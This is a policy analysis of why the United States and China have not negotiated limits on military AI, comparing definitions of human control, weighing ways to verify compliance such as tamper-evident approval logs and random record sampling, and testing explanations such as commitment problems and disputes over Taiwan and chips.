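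A visit to China by Hegseth and Paparo is also uncertain. Stephen Orlins, then head of the National Committee on US-China Relations, raised the prospect on 6 November, but neither government had confirmed it, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing for a Diplomatic* (2026). When a reporter asked about it a week later, Chinese defence ministry spokesperson Chen Xi said only that the two sides were coordinating on dialogues at different levels, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). As of 3 December, The Korea Times still described the trip as speculation, although its sources said Washington had been preparing separate visits by Hegseth and Colby for months. If Hegseth goes, a signed memorandum with names, telephone numbers and a time limit for replies would be much stronger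 evidence for Smith's claim than the visit itself.

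## Defining human control and checking that it is kept

If American and Chinese officials do put military AI on an agenda, they will have to agree on what counts as a human decision before they can check that humans are making it. Suppose an officer on a destroyer switches the ship's air defences to automatic, and over the next two minutes they shoot down 30 drones. The crew has broken the rule if human control means that a person approves each shot, but not if it means that a person chose to switch the system on. Even with every record from the ship, an inspector couldn't tell whether the crew had complied unless the two governments had agreed on which definition applied.

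### What each side's wording would allow

The American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", comes from Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). US officials chose the vague wording on purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a US government paper from 2018 that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term", because no single level of judgement suits every weapon.

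Setting the level of human control case by case is reasonable, since a crew under missile attack has seconds to decide and the planner of a bombing raid may have days. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the Pentagon missed a chance to clear up the ambiguity when it revised the directive. The ambiguity matters more between rivals than inside the Pentagon, because Beijing can't tell whether the United States has kept to a level that American officials choose each time.

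China instead describes the weapons it would ban. In China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), it used its criteria from 2018 to define "unacceptable" weapons:

- Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive, or has other means, to kill.
- Autonomy: no human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop the weapon once it has started.
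- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims whatever the conditions and whoever the target.
- Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The proposed ban covers only weapons that meet all five. "Acceptable" weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time.

The table applies both texts to six examples. The answers are interpretations, since neither government has ruled on these cases.

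| Weapon | US directive | China's 2022 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself while the crew can stop it | Allowed, without the special review by senior officials | Acceptable |
| Drone that finds and attacks radars, with a working radio link | Allowed after senior review | Acceptable if an operator can call it off at any time |
| The same drone without a radio link | Allowed after senior review | In neither category: nobody can suspend it, but it doesn't kill indiscriminately |
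| Jammer that chooses by itself which equipment to disable | Allowed, without senior review | Not banned, because it isn't lethal |
| Software that recommends targets for an officer to approve | Probably outside the directive unless it is part of a weapon | Not banned, because a person intervenes |
| Weapon that kills anyone it meets, can't be stopped and learns unexpected abilities | Not banned by name, but the directive requires users to obey the law of war | Banned |

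The Chinese ban covers only the last weapon, and the law of war already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians. Canadian diplomats saw another gap, according to *CCW Report*, a newsletter from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. They worried that China's emphasis on lethality would leave states free to build and use non-lethal autonomous weapons.

An American negotiator could learn a lot by asking Chinese counterparts about the drone without a radio link. China's paper doesn't settle that case, even though the country has Harpy drones, which are roughly this kind of weapon.

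The two texts are most alike on the ability to stop a weapon. The Pentagon's principles require that people can "disengage or deactivate" a system that starts to behave in unintended ways, and China wants them to be able to suspend one at any time. A shared rule could therefore require that a trained person be able to stop a weapon until it strikes. Drafters would need an exception for ordinary homing missiles, which nobody can recall but which a person has usually aimed at a particular target. They would also have to decide what a drone should do when an enemy jams its link and its operator can't stop it.

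This rule would be much easier to understand than "human control", but it wouldn't require anyone to approve an attack. The officer whose air defences shot down 30 drones would comply with it as long as the defences had an off switch.

The American wording may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated directive is known to have appeared. If a Chinese delegation accepted the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", the Pentagon could change its meaning each year. Any agreement should therefore contain its own definition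 rather than refer to national policy.

Beijing would rather discuss this in a larger group. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to a UN meeting that November, calls the UN convention on conventional weapons the most appropriate forum for discussing autonomous weapons. The paper doesn't repeat the five criteria, but that doesn't mean China has dropped them.

### What the Brookings-Tsinghua experts settled

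The best-known unofficial attempt to compare definitions is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). Participants have included Xiao Qian, CISS's deputy director, and R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The two institutions held 14 rounds between October 2019 and June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

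The participants noticed early on that they couldn't understand each other's positions precisely without shared definitions, according to a transcript from Brookings (2025). The American and Chinese experts each wrote their own glossary so that each side could see what the other meant. The American list, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), came out on 30 August 2024. At a round in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its list in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

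China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", which is misleading because the two sides share a list of topics but not definitions. No term has an agreed definition that negotiators could use. At least ten of the 20 terms from Munich also seem to have no American definition published from this work, and neither institution has said why. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that the aim was to understand "why we define things differently".

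The American entry for "meaningful human control" sets three conditions. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to be sure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that control is effective. An officer who approves recommendations without time to look at the evidence would not meet these conditions, but would still be "involved" in the sense of Bessent's Shenzhen formula.

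The Pentagon, however, uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" rather than "meaningful human control," and the glossary quotes it in a separate entry. None of the glossary's definitions is official, according to its introduction, so even if the Chinese experts adopted the American entry word for word, neither government would have agreed to anything. American specialists also disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026).

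There is no public evidence that officials have used the glossaries. The case that the dialogue had influence is strongest on nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* lists agreement on stressing human control over nuclear decisions among the dialogue's results, and Biden and Xi affirmed the same idea in Lima. The experts may have made the idea more familiar in Beijing, but Washington had also asked Beijing directly for such a promise, so the two leaders could easily have affirmed it without the experts' work.

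The work may have had an effect even though officials haven't publicly acknowledged it. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded at a UN conference, Edelman said unofficial talks are useful partly because governments have "total deniability". Officials can use an idea without saying where they got it.

On the same podcast Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre, called the Biden administration's 2024 AI talks in Geneva "shambolic". He said the delegations had arrived with different expectations about the agenda and the results. Exchanging the two glossaries before the next official round, and asking each delegation to mark the entries it couldn't accept, would take little effort and avoid some of this mismatch.

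Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua has suggested a more precise method for nuclear weapons, which is to divide nuclear systems and possible conflicts into separate steps of deployment and decision-making and identify the risks of AI at each one. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and control unrealistic, so the two governments would have to agree on which steps to keep free of it. The need for this precision is clear in Sun's own essay, where he describes the Lima consensus as keeping nuclear weapons "always under human control", which is much broader than human control over the decision to use them.

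### Why software is harder to check than missiles

Limits on military software are harder to verify than limits on nuclear missiles. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which take months to build. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia also allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, at which inspectors could count the warheads on a missile without seeing how they worked. A program that selects targets can't be photographed or counted in this way. It fits on a memory stick, and an armed force could delete it in front of inspectors while keeping copies elsewhere.

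Software can also change overnight, so a Chinese inspector who examined a drone one day would have no way of knowing whether it was running the same program the next. The Pentagon's directive requires a new senior review when a weapon's algorithms differ substantially from the approved version, but American officials decide what counts as substantial.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking human control than it was to checking missiles, because the information that would prove human control is often mixed up with information that would help to defeat the weapon. Knowing how many warheads a missile carries doesn't help an inspector stop it, but someone who learns how a drone recognises a tank may be able to paint a tank so that the drone ignores it.

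An outside observer can't tell from an attack whether a person approved it, and a drone's radio traffic could be a request for approval or just video. Jamming may provide a clue, because a drone that keeps selecting new targets after losing its link can't be receiving approval for each one. Even then, its owner could say that an officer had approved attacks across the whole area in advance.

Recent research on verifying AI agreements doesn't help much with checking that humans keep control of military AI. In a 2025 paper, Mauricio Baker and colleagues described several ways to check on AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. These methods rely on data centres being large and their chips scarce, but a drone might need only one fairly ordinary chip. The methods would work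 better for a large model that advises a headquarters from a data centre, though they would show which program was running and not whether an officer had questioned its advice.

Governments may lack this information themselves, and a government that doesn't monitor its own AI systems can't give a rival reliable information about them. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials working on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four said their projects' requirements weren't in line with the Pentagon's own principles for responsible AI. The office that helps teach those principles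 had filled only three of its ten authorised posts as of February. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole Pentagon, and some were at an early stage.

### Five possible checks

| Check | What it would reveal | What it would expose to a rival | How a government could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations of policy | The official rules, in words the other side can quote back | Almost nothing | Change the internal rules and keep quiet |
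| Exchanges on testing | Whether operators catch the software's mistakes | Which mistakes the software makes | Test a different version, or use a hand-picked crew |
| Notification of exercises | When and where forces will train with AI | The timetable and some capabilities | Leave AI out of the notice, or switch it off for visitors |
| Observation of command procedures | Who decides at each step and how long they take | The staffing, layout and speed of a command post | Rehearse a performance |
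| Tamper-evident logs of human approval | Whether somebody recorded an approval at the time and left it unaltered | Targets and timing, if inspectors read the records | Record false approvals, or attack without using the log |

Declarations are the easiest check, but a country can change its internal guidance without the other side noticing. In April 2026, for example, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. Under the old approach, a human initiates actions. The revised text describes an expected move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

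A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the doctrine described the future. But anyone in Beijing who relied on public statements would have missed the change. The document is unclassified, so the two governments could exchange texts like it privately without revealing secrets.

The United States and China could use an exchange on testing to check whether human control is real, as long as the tests measure people as well as software. Each side could run a trial in which a decision-support system is set to recommend a wrong target once in every 20 cases, and count how often officers reject it. Officers who catch nearly all the errors are probably checking the recommendations, while those who catch almost none are approving them without checking. Neither military would want to share a bad result,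 and an enemy could exploit the kinds of error that officers tend to miss, so the two sides could begin by exchanging the design of the trial and keeping the scores to themselves.

Xiao Qian supports confidence-building measures for military AI and joint discussions on AI evaluation. Sun is more cautious and would rather develop principles the two governments already share than rush into detailed military talks. An exchange on test design would suit both fairly well.

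Notification could build on the invitations to exercises under the 2014 memorandum. The host could state in the invitation whether uncrewed craft or decision-support systems will take part, and at which points a person has to approve their actions. This would help a captain who meets the same drones at sea a month later, but it wouldn't show how the forces behave when no visitors are present.

American and Russian officers have tried a limited form of observation. At the end of 1999, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado and watched shared missile-warning data, in case old computers misread the new year and caused a false alarm. They worked in a special centre, not the actual American warning headquarters. The United States and China could similarly observe each other's officers responding to a simulated attack in a replica command post. Visitors would see whether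 the officers ask for a second source before reporting a launch, but a government could train a team to follow careful procedures that its real crews skip.

Logs would be the most technical check. When an officer approves an attack, the system records the time, the officer's identity and what was on the screen. It then computes a short code from this record and the previous record's code. Altering an old record changes its code and all the later ones. If the Americans gave the Chinese the latest code every evening, the Chinese would learn nothing about the attacks but could later detect a change to the records used to compute it.

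The code can't show that the original record was true, because an officer might have lent out a pass, or a program might have pressed the button in the officer's name. The Pentagon already requires autonomous weapons to have anti-tamper mechanisms and data that "relevant personnel" can audit, so some of the equipment should exist, but letting Chinese inspectors use it would be a much larger step.

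### Illustration: how many records to inspect

Suppose that a navy's weapons carry out 1,000 attacks in a series of exercises, and that 50 of them, or 5%, have no human approval. An inspector draws some of the records at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that every record in the sample is in order is 0.95 multiplied by itself once for each record. The chance of finding at least one unapproved attack is what remains:

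P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of records that show no approval, and n is the number of records in the sample. With 10 records, P is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. With 50 records, it is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%. (The formula is slightly inexact when the inspector can't draw the same record twice, but the difference is small here.)

Rare breaches are much harder to find. If only 1% of attacks lacked approval, a sample of 50 records would have a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and the inspector would need about 300 records for a 95% chance.

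These figures assume that the inspector chooses the records and that the records are accurate. If the navy chooses them, it can hand over 50 of the 950 good ones, and the chance of finding a breach falls from 92% to zero. If it forges approvals for 45 of the 50 bad records, only 0.5% of the records show a breach, and a random sample of 50 finds one 22% of the time. If it never logs the 50 unapproved attacks, the inspector draws from 950 good records and finds nothing. In all three cases 5% of the attacks had no approval, but the chance of finding a breach depends on the records the inspector can see.

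Two precautions can make some of this cheating harder. The navy could hand over the codes for all its records before the inspector draws any numbers, so that it couldn't replace an awkward record afterwards. The inspector could also compare the number of records with the number of attacks that satellites and radar detected. Neither precaution would catch a false approval that someone entered at the time of the attack.

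One attack with no recorded approval wouldn't prove bad faith either, because a clerk may have lost the record or a radio link may have failed. The two sides would have to agree beforehand on how many missing approvals amount to a breach. They would also have to decide whether switching on the ship's air defences counts as one approval for all 30 shots or leaves each shot unapproved.

American records would reveal more than Chinese ones. The United States could draw on recent strikes in its war with Iran, which could show what officers do in combat. China hasn't fought a major war since 1979, so its records would come mainly from exercises, where taking time to approve every shot puts nobody in danger.

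## Why no negotiated agreement has followed

The two governments would need an agreement before inspectors could check anything. They have not negotiated a text that limits how their armed forces use AI and specifies how the limit applies, for example to a warning program or to a drone that has lost contact with its operator. The Lima pledge has common wording but doesn't specify how it applies, and the Shenzhen pledge lacks even common wording.

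No public evidence shows that American and Chinese officials have ever started negotiating such an agreement. An explanation therefore has to account for why negotiations never began. It also has to fit with the presidents' 2024 pledge about nuclear weapons and their governments' return to discussing civilian AI in 2026. Former officials and analysts have offered or implied several explanations, and more than one could be true.

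### Neither side could check on the other

Chris McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any AI safety agreement with Beijing would be impossible to verify. He was writing before the May 2026 summit and about AI in general, but the argument is at least as strong for military software, which satellites can't photograph.

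The difficulty of verifying promises does not appear to be the main obstacle. Nobody can check the Lima pledge, and the presidents made it anyway, so this difficulty can't explain why they have made no further pledges of that kind. The two governments also have no rule written for uncrewed ships that approach a foreign warship, although either navy could check compliance with radar.

Real disputes over verification also tend to become public. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning all nuclear tests but couldn't agree on how many suspicious tremors inspectors could investigate on site each year. The United States reduced its demand to seven, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In 1963 they agreed to ban all tests except underground ones. Each side could detect the banned tests from a distance. Neither the United States nor China has publicly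 proposed any inspections for military AI.

Verification would matter much more if the two governments tried to write detailed limits. The difficulty of verifying compliance could well prevent an agreement on decision-support systems even if both presidents wanted one.

### Each side expects a military advantage

The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said the United States had to stay ahead in the same interview in which he announced the Shenzhen pledge. PLA authors expect that faster decisions will win battles. According to McGuire, Beijing worries more about falling further behind than about terrorists misusing AI. He estimated that China was eight months behind, which is close enough for its leaders to believe they can catch up.

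Governments that think this way are likely to give up only what they don't want, which fits the record well. The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither government has said it wants a machine to make. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons covers only those that hardly any military would buy. Both governments have avoided limits on the systems they are funding.

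Some people on each side also think their country is negotiating from strength. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* reports that in May, Bessent doubted the two countries would be having the same discussions if China had the lead. Asia Times reported that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If each government expects its position to improve, each has a reason to delay an agreement.

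However, rivals sometimes limit weapons they value. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restrict missile defences while both were building them. Each side can give up an expected advantage more easily if it believes the other will too.

### The commitment problem

Even when a deal would benefit both sides, they can fail to make it because at least one would have a reason to break it later. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War" made it central to the study of war.

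Suppose both governments promise to give officers at least a minute to check each target software recommends. The scores in the table are invented, with the American score first and higher scores better.

| | China keeps the promise | China secretly breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps the promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States secretly breaks it** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China keeps the promise, the United States scores 3 by keeping it too and 4 by breaking it, because its forces could strike faster. If China breaks the promise, the United States scores 0 by keeping it and 1 by breaking it. Breaking it is better for Washington whatever China does, and the same is true for Beijing. Both therefore break it and score 1, although each would score 3 if both kept it. This can happen even if neither government wants a war.

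Neither government wants a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, so secretly breaking a promise to leave that decision to humans might be worth only 2. A government that expects the other to keep its word then does best by keeping its own. This is probably why the presidents could make the Lima pledge without any way to check it.

Checks can change the result even when they are imperfect. Let q be the chance that the other side discovers a breach early and stops complying too, which leaves both with 1. Breaking the promise is then worth:

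4 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q

Keeping the promise is worth 3, so cheating is the better choice only if q, the chance of discovery, is below one-third. If AI improves until a secret breach is worth 7, cheating is worth 7 − 6q and is the better choice unless q is at least two-thirds. Negotiators know that a promise both sides would keep today might fail after two years of progress in AI.

McGuire proposes "maximum pressure", in which Washington would tighten chip controls until the American lead grows from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then be more likely to keep an agreement, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect a breach and that Washington would retaliate. In the example, this would raise both q and the penalty for a discovered breach. An opinion article on Townhall made a related point in May, that the Geneva talks had failed because Washington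 lacked leverage it had since gained.

This plan is weak because it deals only with China's compliance. If the United States were two years ahead, it would have less reason to accept a limit on its own forces, and China would have few ways to punish it for breaking one. Domino Theory also reported that some experts expect tighter controls to antagonise Beijing and put the talks at risk.

### Taiwan, chips and the trade truce

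*MAD problem* reports that American diplomats complain of China's long history of manipulating dialogue for political gain. If they are right, talks would be likely to stop when a dispute arises and resume when Washington gives way. The article also cites people familiar with the Geneva talks, who said Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. "Refused" may be too strong, since the White House described an exchange about safety at the time.

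| Date | Dispute | What happened to talks |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | China cancelled three sets of military talks |
| May 2024 | US chip controls | The Geneva meeting took place, but no second round followed |
| July 2024 | US arms sales to Taiwan | China suspended the arms control talks |
| October–November 2024 | Chinese exercise around Taiwan; US actions over Taiwan | The crisis working group met and Xi made the Lima pledge, but China's defence minister declined to meet Austin |
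| December 2025 | US arms package for Taiwan | MMCA officers still met in May 2026 |
| May 2026 | Impasse over Nvidia's H200 chips | The presidents agreed to start the 2026 AI dialogue |
| November 2026 | New US limits on remote access to chips | The presidents and the MMCA officers met; neither government confirmed an AI round |

Disputes over Taiwan have interrupted talks more often than disputes over chips have, though not every time. China has not publicly cancelled a meeting on AI over chip controls. In May 2026 it announced the dialogue despite the impasse over the H200 chip, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. Chip disputes can still affect the discussions themselves, as they did in Geneva.

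The chip restrictions of November 2026 were a harder test because they came just before a summit. They are meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they can't import. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese-headquartered company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule also requires licences for certain advanced computing items going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

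The rule took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Beijing had threatened countermeasures two days earlier, but its account of the meeting didn't mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. China then extended its suspension of restrictions on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to Mint's *Why firms may not reverse their costly supply-chain moves*. So Beijing protested without breaking off wider relations. The missing round of AI talks might be quiet retaliation or an ordinary delay.

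Bessent's own department helped create this friction. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the work on it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The official who leads the AI dialogue therefore also helps decide which chips China can use. This gives him something to bargain with but makes it harder to keep the dialogue separate from chip controls.

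The AI dialogue is also linked to the trade truce. In Busan in October 2025, the two countries suspended tariffs of 24% on each other's goods and kept tariffs of 10%. They later moved the arrangement's expiry from 10 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, according to The Business Times' *China extends pause on 24% US tariffs to January, keeps 10% rate*. China has warned that it may adjust its countermeasures if Trump replaces the emergency tariffs that the US Supreme Court overturned. Bessent and He will have to deal with this deadline as well as AI. If the AI dialogue continues after the truce lapses, that would show the two are less closely linked than they appear.

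### The armed forces were not in the AI talks

In *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (CNAS, 2026), Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed that experts work out what human control of nuclear weapons means in practice and that the two armed forces develop principles for conventional weapons. Their proposal implies that the Lima pledge remained a single sentence partly because the people who operate the weapons never discussed it.

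Nobody from the PLA or the Pentagon appears on the published participant lists, though these may be incomplete. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* described the Geneva meeting as "focused on AI military applications", which is hard to reconcile with either government's account or the officials they sent.

The absence of military officers from the talks is probably not the main cause, because the two armed forces have met regularly since 2024 and the public accounts of their meetings never mention AI. Governments also choose whom to send, so the absence of officers may reflect a lack of interest in the subject. Still, it helps to explain why nobody has done the easy preparatory work, such as deciding what "the decision to use nuclear weapons" includes. Presidents can affirm a statement without officers present, but working out how it applies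 requires someone who knows the command systems.

### Beijing may fear exposing a weaker force

A weaker military has good reason to be secretive, because a rival that knows its weaknesses can plan to exploit them. American analysts have long explained China's silence about its nuclear forces this way, and the argument extends to AI. Stokes and Remler wrote that US forces had used AI in campaigns against Venezuela and Iran, while the Chinese military's ambitions were "clear but untested".

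The available testimony describes a Chinese fear of being held back rather than a fear of transparency. Sullivan said that Beijing sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap", according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). McGuire wrote that leading PLA strategists call arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages.

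A government that feared exposure would accept general declarations but refuse to discuss details. China accepted the Lima pledge and has refused to talk about its nuclear build-up. But such a government should also become more open as its forces improve, and China has shown little sign of that even though its nuclear arsenal has grown quickly, and strong armed forces keep secrets too. Washington could test this explanation by offering an exchange that reveals nothing about performance, such as each side's definitions of "human control" and "autonomous". If Beijing refused even that, fear of exposure would be a poor explanation.

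### American policy changed with the president

Sullivan said he told the incoming Trump team to take up the AI dialogue, but nearly 16 months passed between Trump's inauguration and the agreement in Beijing to hold talks. China raised AI as an area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the presidents didn't discuss it in depth and nothing followed, according to Stokes and Remler. China doesn't seem to have been the main source of delay at that point.

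The change of president can't fully explain the lack of an agreement. Biden's officials held no second round in the eight months after Geneva, and military AI stayed off the published agenda after Trump restarted the talks.

Trump's opposition to global AI regulation doesn't necessarily rule out a bilateral limit on weapons, which would involve no global regulator and would cost most AI companies little. Hours before he met Xi in Shenzhen, he told other leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. The next day he promised "joint guardrails" with China. He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", Frudd reported.

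Changes of president also make American promises less credible. In 2018 Trump withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran that the Obama administration had negotiated. Chinese officials can reasonably ask whether the next president would keep a political pledge that Trump made.

### Which explanations fit best

Expected military advantage and the commitment problem best explain why the presidents affirmed the one promise that required almost nothing of their armed forces. The same two causes would probably block serious limits on decision-support systems or autonomous weapons today.

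They don't explain the lack of smaller steps, such as rules for uncrewed ships or a shared definition. The most likely reason for that is that neither president has publicly ordered defence officials to work on them. China also worries that safety rules would make American surveillance easier, which may hold back rules at sea. McGuire adds that American and Soviet leaders signed their first hotline and test-ban agreements only nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that Chinese leaders have had no comparable scare.

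Disputes over Taiwan explain several interruptions, and the change of president explains part of the delay. This ranking of causes is based on a handful of meetings and on accounts from people with reputations to protect, most of them American. If defence officials started negotiating and then disagreed over inspections, verification would rank much higher.

### The case for a narrow agreement

According to VOA, McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The Heritage Foundation (2026) accepted limited cooperation but advised Trump to avoid any outcome that would strengthen China's position or reduce American leverage.

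Stokes and Remler are more hopeful. They call military AI the most tractable part of the AI agenda because both governments want to avoid unintended escalation. Economic and social issues are harder, in their view, because the two countries' companies compete for markets and their political systems handle social disruption differently. They add that talks would let Washington explain how it would respond to particular Chinese actions, which could strengthen deterrence, and that Washington would look like the responsible party if China walked out.

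Others favour narrow steps on civilian AI. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) argued that conditions had improved since Geneva because China was investing more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks. Singer wanted the two sides to compare testing methods but not reveal how they try to make models disclose sensitive data. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) called for "AI safety in parallel", which he described as modest but vital. Each country would improve its own safeguards without waiting for the other, so neither would have to rely on the other's promises.

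McGuire also thinks that dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, so the two camps differ mainly over whether small steps lead to larger ones. The Lima pledge is a discouraging example. The 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea is more encouraging, because the two defence establishments added rules for aircraft within a year. The memorandum provided for new annexes, which the Lima pledge does not.

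### How a weak agreement could do harm

A vague promise can create new disputes. The 2015 pledge on hacking covered theft intended to give companies a commercial advantage, but ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* pointed out that neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". The word "major" in Bessent's account of Shenzhen could cause the same problem, leaving the two governments to argue about bad faith on top of the original crisis.

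A weak agreement could also restrain the United States more than China, because Congress, auditors and journalists might expose an American breach while a Chinese one could stay secret. Stokes and Remler reply that the United States already has a published policy on military AI, so its diplomats can promote responsible behaviour without giving up capabilities. Their argument holds only while US promises match that policy, and the Pentagon has orders to revise its directive on autonomous weapons every year.

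The Lima pledge could also create false reassurance. A president who believed it had dealt with AI and nuclear weapons might pay less attention to the use of AI in early warning, which the pledge doesn't cover. There is little sign that this has happened, and members of Congress have kept asking for stronger rules.

The harm would be greatest if one government gave up something valuable in return for a weak promise. Singer rejects any deal that trades chips for safety commitments, and the argument is even stronger when nobody can check the pledge. If Washington relaxed the November chip rule in exchange for another pledge like the one from Lima, Chinese companies would gain computing power immediately, but Washington could not tell whether the PLA had changed anything.
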